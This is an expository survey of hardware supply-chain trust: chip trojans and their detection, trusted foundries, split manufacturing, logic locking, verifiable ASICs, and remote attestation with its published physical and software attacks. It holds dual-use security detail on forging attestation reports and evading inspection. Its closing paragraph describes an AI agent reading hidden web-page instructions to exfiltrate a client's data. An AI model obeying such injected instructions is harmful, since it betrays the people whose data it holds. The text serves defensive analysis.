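The three misses on the 28-nanometer chip could have happened because the pictures were too poor, in which case a better microscope would help, or because the cells themselves look alike, in which case it might not. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same pictures to find out which.

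They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias. For each type they lined up 50 examples, where available, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise in individual pictures. They then compared every two types that had the same width but did different jobs, using the score

d = 1 − (matching vias ÷ all vias in both cells)

A score of 0 means the patterns are identical. In one example, two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 match, so the score d is 0.25.

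The average score was between 0.63 and 0.65 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28-nanometer one. Five pairs in the 28-nanometer library scored 0, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometers and none at 65. Most of the closest pairs have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

Both explanations are partly right, but neither accounts for the three misses. Dorschel and colleagues' detection method found all 24 replaced cells in the original pictures, including those three, so better software was enough to find them. The new method raised fewer false alarms than the old one on the 90- and 28-nanometer chips, but it raised more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometer chip, where it mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.

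The original changes were random, but a real attacker could choose a pair that scores 0. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this on layouts of Ibex, a processor core with a public design. They made the processor treat every program as having full privileges by swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer version and three in a 65-nanometer version. They didn't manufacture either version, but the existing pictures show what the swapped cells would look like. This trojan is always on, so a test program that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. Adding a trigger would take many more cells, giving an inspector more to find.

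Designers can also avoid the problem. Dorschel and colleagues laid out the 28-nanometer Ibex again without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, and its area, delay and power use each rose by less than 0.05%. A foundry could still insert one of those cells, but it would not look like any cell in the design.

They expect smaller processes to be worse. This is plausible because tighter spacing leaves less room for variety. But they had only one library for each size, so the difference at 28 nanometers could be specific to that library. Neither team tested the much smaller processes used in the most advanced chips.

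### How an "invisible" trojan became visible

Dorschel and colleagues left out dopant changes, such as the random number generator trojan that Becker and colleagues expected microscope inspection to miss. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that a dedicated setup might eventually identify the dopants, but thought this impractical for millions of small transistors.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014), published about a year after the trojan was first described, showed that the dopants could be seen with a technique chip makers already used to find faults. At a suitable setting, a microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the chip's surface than it delivers, leaving the surface positively charged. Electrons then flow in from the surrounding silicon to replace the lost ones. A metal contact connected to a large conducting region regains electrons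 easily, while one connected to a small region stays positive and pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so fewer reach the detector and the contact looks darker. The dopants determine the size of the conducting region and therefore the brightness of the contact.

The test chip was made with a 180-nanometer process and held circuits whose function depended only on their dopants, a design meant to stop competitors from copying them. After polishing the chip down to its contacts, Sugawara and colleagues could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon, which looked nearly identical under an optical microscope. Distinguishing all four can take up to 16 times as many pictures as photographing a layer of wiring.

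When researchers call a trojan undetectable, they can only mean that the methods they considered would miss it. An attacker must choose a design before the chip is made, while inspectors can examine it years later with better instruments. But Sugawara and colleagues examined a regular array on an old process and knew what they were looking for. Dorschel and colleagues expect scanning an entire modern chip for dopants to be extremely expensive.

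### Inspecting a sample

Inspection destroys the chip, so a customer can inspect only a sample and has to use chips that nobody has opened. Suppose a fraction f of a large batch contains a trojan, and an inspector picks n chips at random and never overlooks a trojan in a chip that has one. The chance of missing the attack is

P = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the batch is altered, 300 inspections miss the attack about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. If one chip in 10,000 is altered, they miss it 97% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would mean destroying about 30,000 chips. Even 300 inspections would take one microscope about 15 months at the rate Puschner and colleagues imaged their small 28-nanometer chip.

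The team member who spoke to COMPAMED said that checking a few random chips could rule out trojans in a batch with high probability. This is true if the foundry altered every chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could make a second set of masks and alter only part of a batch, if the attack were valuable enough to justify the cost.

Masks print whole wafers, so an attack of this kind would probably affect many chips from the same wafer. An inspector could open one or two chips from every wafer, but would need the foundry's records to know which wafer each chip came from. An attacker could instead swap a single chip during packaging or shipping. If B's company is the target, the altered chip may be the only one in the world, and inspecting other chips of the same model would not reveal the swap.

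### Looking inside without opening the chip

A non-destructive method would let customers inspect the chips they intend to use. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip if the packaging leaves the back exposed. In 2023, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang proposed inspecting chips this way while they are still in a device.

Infrared pictures are quick to take but coarse. An ordinary lens can't separate details much smaller than half the light's wavelength, which is about 500 nanometers here. The average cell on Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometer chip would fit in a square about 800 nanometers wide. Infrared could therefore reveal a large extra block of circuitry, but not whether a particular cell is a buffer or an inverter. Some newer designs put power wiring on the back of the chip, and Semiconductor Engineering's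 *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices* notes that this blocks the infrared view of the transistors.

X-rays can show much finer detail. In X-ray ptychography, a narrow beam illuminates overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records how each spot scatters it, and software computes an image that fits all the measurements. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional model. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe using the technique to map the wiring in part of a 22-nanometer Intel processor. They also describe a later version that can image a chip without destroying it. *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the resolution has since improved from 19 to 4 nanometers.

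Speed is the main obstacle. The 4-nanometer system, described in *Nature* in 2024, records about 14,000 resolution elements a second, each roughly the smallest volume it can distinguish. At that rate, scanning a layer one millimeter square and one micrometer deep would take about 35 years. A coarser scan needs far fewer measurements, and an inspector could limit the finest scan to a few critical circuits. The method also requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays.

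Researchers are working on both problems. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, imaged part of a 130-nanometer chip without an accelerator. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* shortens scans by using software that relies on chips' regular design rules to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements. This is risky for trojan detection, because software trained on normal chips might draw a normal circuit where the real one is unusual. An X-ray map of the wiring would also miss Becker and colleagues' trojan, which leaves the wiring unchanged.

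### What the inspector has to trust

The reference file has to come from the chip's designer, because a foundry that altered the layout could hand over the altered version. Puschner and colleagues assume that the designer's original layout is clean. If infected design software had added a trojan to it, the chip and the file would still match. A's company would also have to persuade the designer of chip C to share a layout that it probably treats as a trade secret.

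The file may not be fully independent of the foundry either, since the standard cells often come from the foundry's library. Puschner and colleagues avoided relying on the library's drawings by comparing each cell with another of the same type on the same chip. This works well for a type that appears thousands of times, but some types appear only once or twice. If the foundry replaced the only cell of its type, the inspector would have nothing on that chip to compare it with. A second chip wouldn't help if the foundry had made the same change to it.

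The customer should also choose the samples, after delivery, because a foundry that picks them can send clean ones.

The microscope and the computer that processes its pictures usually come from other companies, so they are more independent of the foundry than the library is. They still contain chips, perhaps from the same foundry, and a corrupted computer could replace the picture of a trojan with a clean one. It would have to recognize the chip under inspection and identify the cells to hide. An inspector can make this harder by having two laboratories examine the same opened chip with different microscopes and separately written software. At least one laboratory could use equipment built before the suspect chip was designed, as Wheeler suggested for compilers. Both laboratories would still depend on the same layout file.

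## Trusted foundries, split manufacturing and chips that prove their results

Inspecting chips is slow and destroys them, so some buyers try to control who makes them instead. The US government has done this for sensitive military chips since 2004. Other methods let a buyer use a foundry it doesn't trust, either by hiding part of the design from the foundry or by checking every result the finished chip produces.

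### The US Trusted Foundry program

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then US deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program the next year, and the Pentagon eventually signed a ten-year contract with IBM, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

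IBM later left the business, agreeing in 2014 to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories, as Coleman (2023) recounts in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. The government of Abu Dhabi owned GlobalFoundries at the time, so the Pentagon had to decide whether to trust the same factories under a foreign owner. It chose to trust them, and in September 2023 it signed a new ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries worth $3.1 billion, as Munoz (2023) reported.

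The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, manages the program and accredits suppliers, including chip designers, mask makers, foundries, packaging plants, test laboratories and brokers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines "trusted" as confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip. Suppliers must keep an assured chain of custody, prevent tampering and protect chips from reverse engineering. In the systems the rule covers, any chip custom-made for a military purpose must come from an accredited supplier.

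Accreditation therefore relies on people and institutions. A panel of 27 experts, led by Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, reviewed the program for Congress and described it as "based on trusting humans". The panel said it was reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that staff with security clearances had not subverted production. The program thus depends on the staff's good intentions, which the clearances and audits give some reason to trust.

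The panel also found that the program mainly protects secrets. The program assumes that good commercial practice keeps a chip free of unwanted changes, but doesn't verify this. DMEA says the program assures both integrity and confidentiality. The panel's narrower description fits DMEA's own definition better, because that definition is about assessing people and processes, not finished chips.

### The cost in access to advanced chips

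DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process in March 2023, and Coleman reported that the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, was already making 3-nanometer chips.

This rule can cause long delays. Engineers on a program to build new military GPS receivers could not find an accredited process that met their requirements for size and power, and the Pentagon refused to exempt them from the rule. They then worked out alternative safeguards, which the Pentagon approved as a pilot. One was to keep military features out of the chip until after manufacture, so that the foundry would never see them. Getting access to the technology took more than two years.

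The Pentagon has since tried to widen its choice of factories. In September 2024 it took charge of a $3 billion effort to make advanced chips for military use, as Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*. In July 2026 Intel completed a defense-backed prototype program tied to 18A, one of its most advanced processes, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*. The same month, Jamison (2026) reported in *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* that DMEA was seeking several US foundries for contracts worth up to $500 million.

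### Measuring production instead of accrediting sites

Modern foundries record nearly every step of production to catch defects. The Pentagon's "quantifiable assurance" approach uses these records to look for tampering. For example, an unexplained delay could have given somebody time to alter a batch, and a difference in processing could mean the foundry singled out one customer's wafers. The approach also covers design, which foundry accreditation doesn't.

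In a pilot, two military contractors designed three chips, which Intel and GlobalFoundries manufactured. Both foundries supplied the requested data, most of which they already collected. The pilot exposed inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data, but Coleman reported that companies' reluctance to share proprietary information was a major barrier. The panel also objected to the name, arguing that nobody can measure assurance, only judge it from evidence.

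The panel rated mask and wafer production as the stages least at risk in an advanced factory, because an intruder would find it extremely hard to change anything unnoticed. It recommended spending more on design, packaging and testing instead. This reasoning is persuasive if the attacker is an outsider or a single corrupt employee, but less so if the foundry's management is involved, because the foundry produces the records that are supposed to reveal the change. A buyer therefore still has to trust whoever supplies the data, even under an approach the panel called "based on trusting data".

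In August 2026 the NSA published a catalog of 18 categories of threat to custom chips and the first of three planned guides to countering them, as Jamison (2026) reported in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*. The guides rate each threat partly by the access, technology and money an attacker would need. According to Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, military programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should add checks for any work done elsewhere.

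### Splitting a chip between two factories

Split manufacturing makes it harder for a foundry to decide where to put a trojan by giving it only part of the design. An advanced foundry that the customer doesn't trust makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. The untrusted foundry can see every logic gate, but not all the connections between them.

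The upper wires are wider than the lower ones, so an older factory can make them. A lower split hides more of the wiring from the untrusted foundry but requires the trusted factory to line up much finer features on another company's wafers.

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started its Trusted Integrated Chips program in 2011 to develop split manufacturing. The agency wanted to combine the performance of overseas foundries with the security of finishing chips in the United States. In 2013 a team at Cornell University described a reprogrammable chip it had made across two foundries.

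### Guessing the missing wires

An attacker can infer many of the hidden connections from the layout. Design software puts connected gates close together to keep wires short, so the attacker can guess that a loose end connects to a nearby gate. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri showed that this method, which they called a proximity attack, could recover 96% of the missing connections in their test circuits.

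An attack published in 2016 by Yujie Wang and colleagues considers all the connections together. It treats them as a network flow problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from many suppliers to many customers. Here, the suppliers are gates that send signals and the customers are gates that need them. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) lists the clues the attack uses:

- Connected gates tend to be close together.
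- Connections rarely form closed loops of logic.
- A gate can drive only a limited electrical load.
- The unfinished wires often point toward their destinations.
- Signals have to arrive on time.

In 2019 Haocheng Li and colleagues trained a neural network on similar clues. On the same small circuits, the network was 1.21 times as accurate as the network-flow attack when the split was above the first metal layer, and 1.12 times as accurate when the split was above the third. It took less than 1% as long as the network-flow attack.

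Larger circuits are harder to attack. *Raise Your Game* describes attacks on a set of large IBM circuits. These attacks could only list possible partners for each wire and did not recover the netlist. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) compared several proximity strategies and found that none recovered every missing connection.

How much these errors matter depends on the attacker's goal. If 1,000 wires are missing and the attacker gets 96% right, 40 are wrong, and a pirated copy of the chip would probably not work. But a trojan may need only one particular wire, such as the one carrying the processor's privilege bit, and the attacker has a good chance of guessing it correctly. An attacker who has stolen the netlist from the design company starts with even more information and only has to match known gates to their positions.

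### Defenses and their overheads

Designers can move gates apart or reroute some wires to mislead the attacker, but this slows signals and uses more power, and small changes don't help much. *Raise Your Game* cites one such defense that, by its inventors' figures, still let an attacker recover 87% of the connections on average. The paper proposes a more drastic method, in which the designer scrambles part of the netlist, lays out the wrong circuit, and corrects it in the upper wiring. The position of the gates then reflects connections that don't exist, and the proximity attacks tested against this method recovered none of the scrambled connections. Rerouting so many signals also slows them and uses more power, so the designer has to limit the scrambling.

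Frank Imeson and colleagues proposed a more exact standard, k-security, in 2013. A layout is k-secure if every gate looks the same as at least k − 1 others, even to an attacker who has the netlist. With k = 8, an attacker who wants to alter a particular gate can either guess, with at best a one-in-eight chance of picking it, or alter all eight and risk discovery. Raising k requires moving more wires to the trusted layers, which makes the chip larger and slower.

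A newer version of the idea splits a whole package. Many advanced processors now consist of several chiplets, small chips that sit side by side on a base called an interposer. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, review designs in which a trusted factory makes the interposer with an older process. All messages between chiplets pass through the interposer, and monitors inside it block forbidden ones. The monitoring reduces performance by about 4%, but the system uses 3.2% less power than one without the protection because shared circuits are moved into the interposer. The monitors check only the traffic between chiplets, so a trojan that corrupts a calculation inside one chiplet can still send the wrong answer in a permitted message.

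### Logic locking

Logic locking hides a design without a second factory. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, and the chip computes correctly only once someone loads the key after manufacture. The foundry sees the entire layout but not the key.

In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed how to recover keys with a SAT solver. The attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip, perhaps one bought on the open market. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip and discards every key that gives the wrong output. These steps repeat until all the remaining keys are equivalent. The attack unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits, which had been locked with six methods.

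Designers responded with locks where each input rules out very few keys, so the attack takes far too long. But a chip locked this way still gives the right answer for almost every input with the wrong key, which makes the lock less useful. Other attacks then found and removed the locking circuits. A foundry making the first batch of a secret military chip may have no working copy to test, so locking could still slow it down, but it offers nothing like a proof.

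### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Hiding part of a design from a foundry doesn't show whether the foundry built the rest correctly. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes checking the chip's results instead. An ASIC is a chip built for one job, and the paper's system, Zebra, uses two. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the prover, which performs the computation and produces a proof of each answer. A trusted factory makes the verifier, a much slower chip that checks the proofs.

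The computation has to be a series of layers, each consisting of additions and multiplications. To avoid repeating every step, the verifier sends the prover random questions that the prover can answer consistently only if it did the computation correctly. The main tool is the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up.

For a small example, take the formula f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab. The prover claims that its values add up to 11 when a and b each take the values 0 and 1. They then exchange these messages:

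1. The prover adds up the values for b = 0 and b = 1, leaving a as a variable, and sends the result, 7a + 2.
2. The verifier checks that this formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11. It then picks a random number for a, say 5, and calculates 7 × 5 + 2 = 37.
3. The prover puts a = 5 into the original formula and sends 11 + 15b.
4. The verifier checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37. It picks a random number for b, say 4, and gets 71.
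5. The verifier works out f(5, 4) for itself. It also gets 71, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 12. The true formula, 7a + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover would have to send a false one, such as 8a + 2. At a = 5 this gives 42 instead of 37, and the prover must then support 42 with another false formula. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula gives the right value only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point.

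Adding four values directly would be easier than running the protocol, but Zebra's sums are much larger. For a layer with 16,384 operations, the sum covers about 268 million combinations of values for its 28 variables, and the protocol needs only 28 rounds. Zebra's formulas are slightly more complicated, and two different ones can agree at two points.

Zebra starts from the claimed output and uses a sumcheck at each layer to turn a claim about that layer into a claim about the one before it. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier already has. Wahby and colleagues' formula puts the chance of accepting a wrong answer below 1 in 10¹⁵ for a computation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations and numbers of about 61 bits. This limit holds however the prover was built and however powerful it is, as long as it can't predict the verifier's questions.

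### When checking is cheaper than computing

The prover does far more work than the computation itself requires, so the arrangement pays only if the advanced chip is vastly more efficient than the trusted one. Wahby and colleagues compared the two chips together with a single trusted chip that does the computation directly. Their formulas and measurements allow a rough estimate for the 20-layer example, assuming that half the operations are multiplications and counting only the energy those use:

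| Chip | Process | Multiplications | Energy for each | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted chip computing directly | 350 nm | 164,000 | 220 nJ | 36 mJ |
| Zebra's verifier | 350 nm | 100,000 | 220 nJ | 22 mJ |
| Zebra's prover | 45 nm | 64 million | 0.21 nJ | 13 mJ |

Zebra roughly breaks even here. With a 7-nanometer prover, the prover's share would almost vanish and the total would fall to about 22 millijoules.

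Wahby and colleagues conclude that Zebra is worthwhile when the two manufacturing processes are more than a decade apart and the computation has tens of thousands of suitable operations. On the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform used in some cryptography, Zebra broke even at about 1,000 points and did two to three times better on larger transforms. It also did about twice as well when computing several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications, another cryptographic operation, at once. These results come from simulations and modeling, because the team didn't manufacture either chip. Even where Zebra is worthwhile, it is orders of magnitude less efficient than using the advanced chip without any checks.

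The verifier also needs data computed in advance. At 10,000 runs a second, a day's data fills a 10-terabyte drive, and a trusted party has to deliver a new drive every day. The cost comparison leaves out the work of preparing these drives because it assumes that thousands of verifiers share that work. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, included this cost and designed a new system, Giraffe, which can still have the lower total cost when it runs several dozen copies of a calculation in parallel.

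### What the proof doesn't protect

Zebra works badly for ordinary programs. Comparisons, operations on single bits and memory lookups take many additions and multiplications to express, so it would usually be easier for the verifier to run the program itself. Program P, which receives A's data and later deletes it, would be a poor candidate for Zebra.

A prover can return the right answer every time and still leak A's input through a radio signal or small changes in its power use. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, and suggest separate power supplies and shielding. They acknowledge that closing every hidden channel is a separate problem.

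The verifier also can't force the prover to produce results. A trojan could shut the prover chip down on a particular date. The verifier would detect this at once and could trigger a safe shutdown, but a system that must keep running would need a backup, such as a trusted chip that does the same work more slowly.

The trusted factory, the people who combine the two chips and whoever prepares the drives remain in the trusted computing base. But it is better to concentrate trust in the verifier than in the prover. The same verifier can check many different computations, so the effort of examining it carefully is spread across them. Its large, old-fashioned transistors are also much easier to photograph than those of an advanced chip. Wahby and colleagues suggest that the verifier could even be software running on an old processor, made before trojans became a concern.

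## Remote attestation: how one machine shows another what it is running

Program P is a poor fit for Zebra, so A's company needs other evidence that chip C is running P. One option is remote attestation, in which a device's hardware writes a statement of which software the device has loaded and signs it with a key that the software can't read. This differs from B's own signed message at the start, which proved little because B's software could sign any hash.

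### Measured boot

The hardware first needs a record of what the machine loaded, and it can't rely on the software already running to provide one. In measured boot, each program therefore hashes the next one before starting it. Engineers call each hash a measurement. The machine keeps the result in a register that software can't overwrite. Software can only add a measurement to it, by the rule

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

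where ‖ means writing one number after the other and H is the hash formula. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts. Many computers keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a small security chip or a protected part of the processor.

Real measurements have 256 bits or more, but three-digit numbers are enough to show the process. Let H write the two numbers side by side, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Suppose someone changes one byte of the operating system, which changes its measurement from 905 to 266:

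| Stage | Clean measurement | Clean register | Altered measurement | Altered register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 905 | 147 | 266 | 505 |
| Program P | 138 | 579 | 138 | 656 |

In the clean case, the operating system's row comes from dividing 412,905 by 997, which leaves a remainder of 147. P's measurement is the same in both cases, but the final register value differs because each value depends on all the earlier ones.

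The altered operating system can't erase its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the operating system ran. It could try to bring the register back to 579 by adding another measurement. This is easy with the toy formula, where adding 605 works. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, finding a suitable number would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries.

A machine with measured boot can load any program, unlike the machine that Lampson and colleagues described, which compared the next program with a stored hash. It records what it loads in a register, and others decide whether to accept that record. Nothing measures the first program in the chain, so that program is a trust root. The register shows only what the machine loaded, so it stays the same if an intruder later takes over the operating system through a bug.

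The TPM also runs code that can have bugs. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a bug in the reference code that manufacturers build on. The bug could let an attacker read data stored in the TPM.

### The challenge and the certificates

A then checks B's machine as follows:

1. A sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The hardware signs the register and the challenge together, using its attestation key.
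3. B returns the signed report, a list of the individual measurements, and a chain of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a particular key.
4. A checks the signature and the challenge, recomputes the register from the list, and compares each measurement with the hash of software it has approved. For P, this can be the hash from A's own reproducible build.
5. A follows the certificates upward. One certificate covers the attestation key, another covers the key that signed the first, and the last carries the signature of the chip's manufacturer, whose public key A already has.

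The challenge stops B from saving a report while it runs P and sending it after switching to another program. A must also ensure that its data goes to the machine it checked, because B could forward the challenge to another machine that is running P and return that machine's report. Engineers try to prevent this by tying the report to the encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing so. None stopped an attack in which the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

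### Confidential computing

With measured boot alone, A has to approve all the main software on B's machine, including an operating system that changes with every update. Confidential computing reduces the amount of software A has to approve. The processor runs P inside a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own small operating system, and encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can still shut the virtual machine down but shouldn't be able to read or change its contents. A no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the host's operating system to keep its data secret.

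In Intel's version, TDX, trusted firmware records each virtual machine's initial state in a launch measurement, which the hardware signs on request. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each piece of memory, which a security processor inside the chip sets up.

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so A also needs a report from B's GPU. Nvidia's recent GPUs can sign such a report and exchange encrypted data with a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

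Each vendor decides which attacks its product should withstand. According to AMD's technical paper, SEV-SNP is meant to protect against an attacker who copies memory from a switched-off machine, but not against one who tampers with memory while a virtual machine is running. Nvidia's H100 GPU doesn't encrypt the memory inside its package because Nvidia's engineers considered that memory out of reach of ordinary probing tools.

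The vendors also exclude many side channels from their threat models. *TDXRay* (2026) shows that a malicious host can use software alone to trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. Its researchers notified Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing to run AI models privately, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD classes such techniques as already known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and advises developers to write code that doesn't reveal secrets through its timing or memory use.

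### Machines in their owner's hands

The exclusion of physical attacks matters most when the machine's owner is the suspect. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Year | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | about $50 | broke Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
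| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | up to $1,000 | took an attestation key from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | under $1,000 | forged Intel reports, passed Nvidia's checks, took secret keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | forged a launch measurement on Intel TDX, interfered with AMD virtual machines |

SGX is an older Intel system that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR5 is the type of memory in current servers.

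The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its software, and B's company has both. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one brief visit is enough to install the device and that the rest of the attack runs in software. It mentions data-center staff, people who handle a server in transit, and governments that can compel access as possible attackers.

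In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for tapping a server's memory. They did it for much less, with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

All of this is possible because of a compromise in how servers encrypt memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. To support a terabyte, Intel adopted encryption that always turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled value, so someone watching the memory can learn from repeated values. In the server designs, the processor also can't check whether encrypted data is current. When DDRop prevents some updates from reaching memory, the processor accepts the old data as current.

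TEE.fail undermines the certificate chain. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single Intel-signed component, and Chuang and colleagues extracted its key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign any report, even one for software running without protection. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and ran AI software unprotected while passing Nvidia's checks. As Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out, the recipient can't tell that a stolen key signed a report. An attacker with the key from one chip can therefore deceive people who have never dealt with the chip's owner, at least until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the chip's certificate.

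Using DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues started a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report containing the false measurement, so the attack doesn't require stealing a key. It worked even in TDX's stronger, optional protection mode.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement says physical attacks such as TEE.fail remain outside its threat model, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD does sell protection against physical attack in other products. In November 2026, it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in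 Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a data center whose operator keeps strangers away from the servers. But some customers use these products because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues examined blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. In one of them, Secret, all the validating machines share a master key, so breaking into a single machine exposed the whole network's private data.

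The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail by real attackers. This is weak reassurance, because an attestation report signed with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one.

An attacker doesn't always need physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious host uses only software to read and change a SEV-SNP virtual machine's memory and to forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both Mior and Skyfall, which also exposes data. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop software attacks by the host, so AMD can't dismiss Mior as out of scope, as it dismissed the interposers. Firmware updates can repair some such flaws. AMD makes the signing key depend on the firmware version, so A can refuse reports from a version with a known flaw.

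### Who still has to be honest

Even without these attacks, trusting a valid report means trusting the chip's maker and the foundry. The maker holds the keys at the top of the certificate chain, so the maker, or a thief who copied those keys, could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist. The maker also writes the firmware that produces the reports. The foundry could add a trojan that leaks the attestation key, or sabotage the circuit that generates it, much as Becker and colleagues altered a random number generator. Some chips instead derive their keys from tiny manufacturing variations, but the foundry must still build the surrounding circuits as designed.

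A must also trust whoever has physical possession of the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only particular processors in known locations. A could likewise require B to run in a third company's data center. That company may have less reason to cheat than B's company does, but A would still be trusting its intentions.

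Using machines from two manufacturers would help A check an answer, because A would be misled only if both gave the same false answer. It wouldn't help keep A's data secret, because both machines would receive the data and either could leak it.

### An agent's log and its assumptions

Some papers on systems for AI agents state their assumptions openly. One is *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which presents PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a person's own computer and blocks actions they have no permission to take. Zhang calls it a kernel, although it runs on top of an ordinary operating system.

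PunkGo stores its records in a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Anyone who has the root can confirm that a record is in the log by using the neighboring hashes on the path from that record to the root. For 10,000 records the path has 14 steps, so the proof consists of 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, which matches the size Zhang measured.

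Zhang assumes that the agents may produce any output. The design relies instead on the kernel following its protocol, the processor and storage working correctly, and nobody finding two records with the same hash. Zhang leaves proving the kernel's code correct for future work.

Zhang excludes attackers with full administrative control of the computer, who can stop PunkGo, rewrite the records and build a new tree. This makes sense for people checking their own agents, since they have little reason to falsify their own logs. But if B's company offered A a PunkGo log as evidence, the company would be the administrator. Zhang suggests running the kernel under a system such as TDX, with remote attestation, and publishing the roots elsewhere. A would then depend on the chip's maker and on whoever has the machine, as before.

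### The gap between identity and behavior

An accurate report identifies the files B's machine loaded. For P this is useful because A's company has read the source code and knows what P does. But B is an AI agent, and much of its behavior comes from its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A hash can show that B has exactly the approved weights, but nobody can work out from them how B will respond to every message.

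B's behavior also depends on what it reads after starting up. Suppose B's weights, code and standing instructions match the approved versions, and B then opens a web page with hidden instructions to send A's data to a stranger. B may obey them without any change to its measurements.

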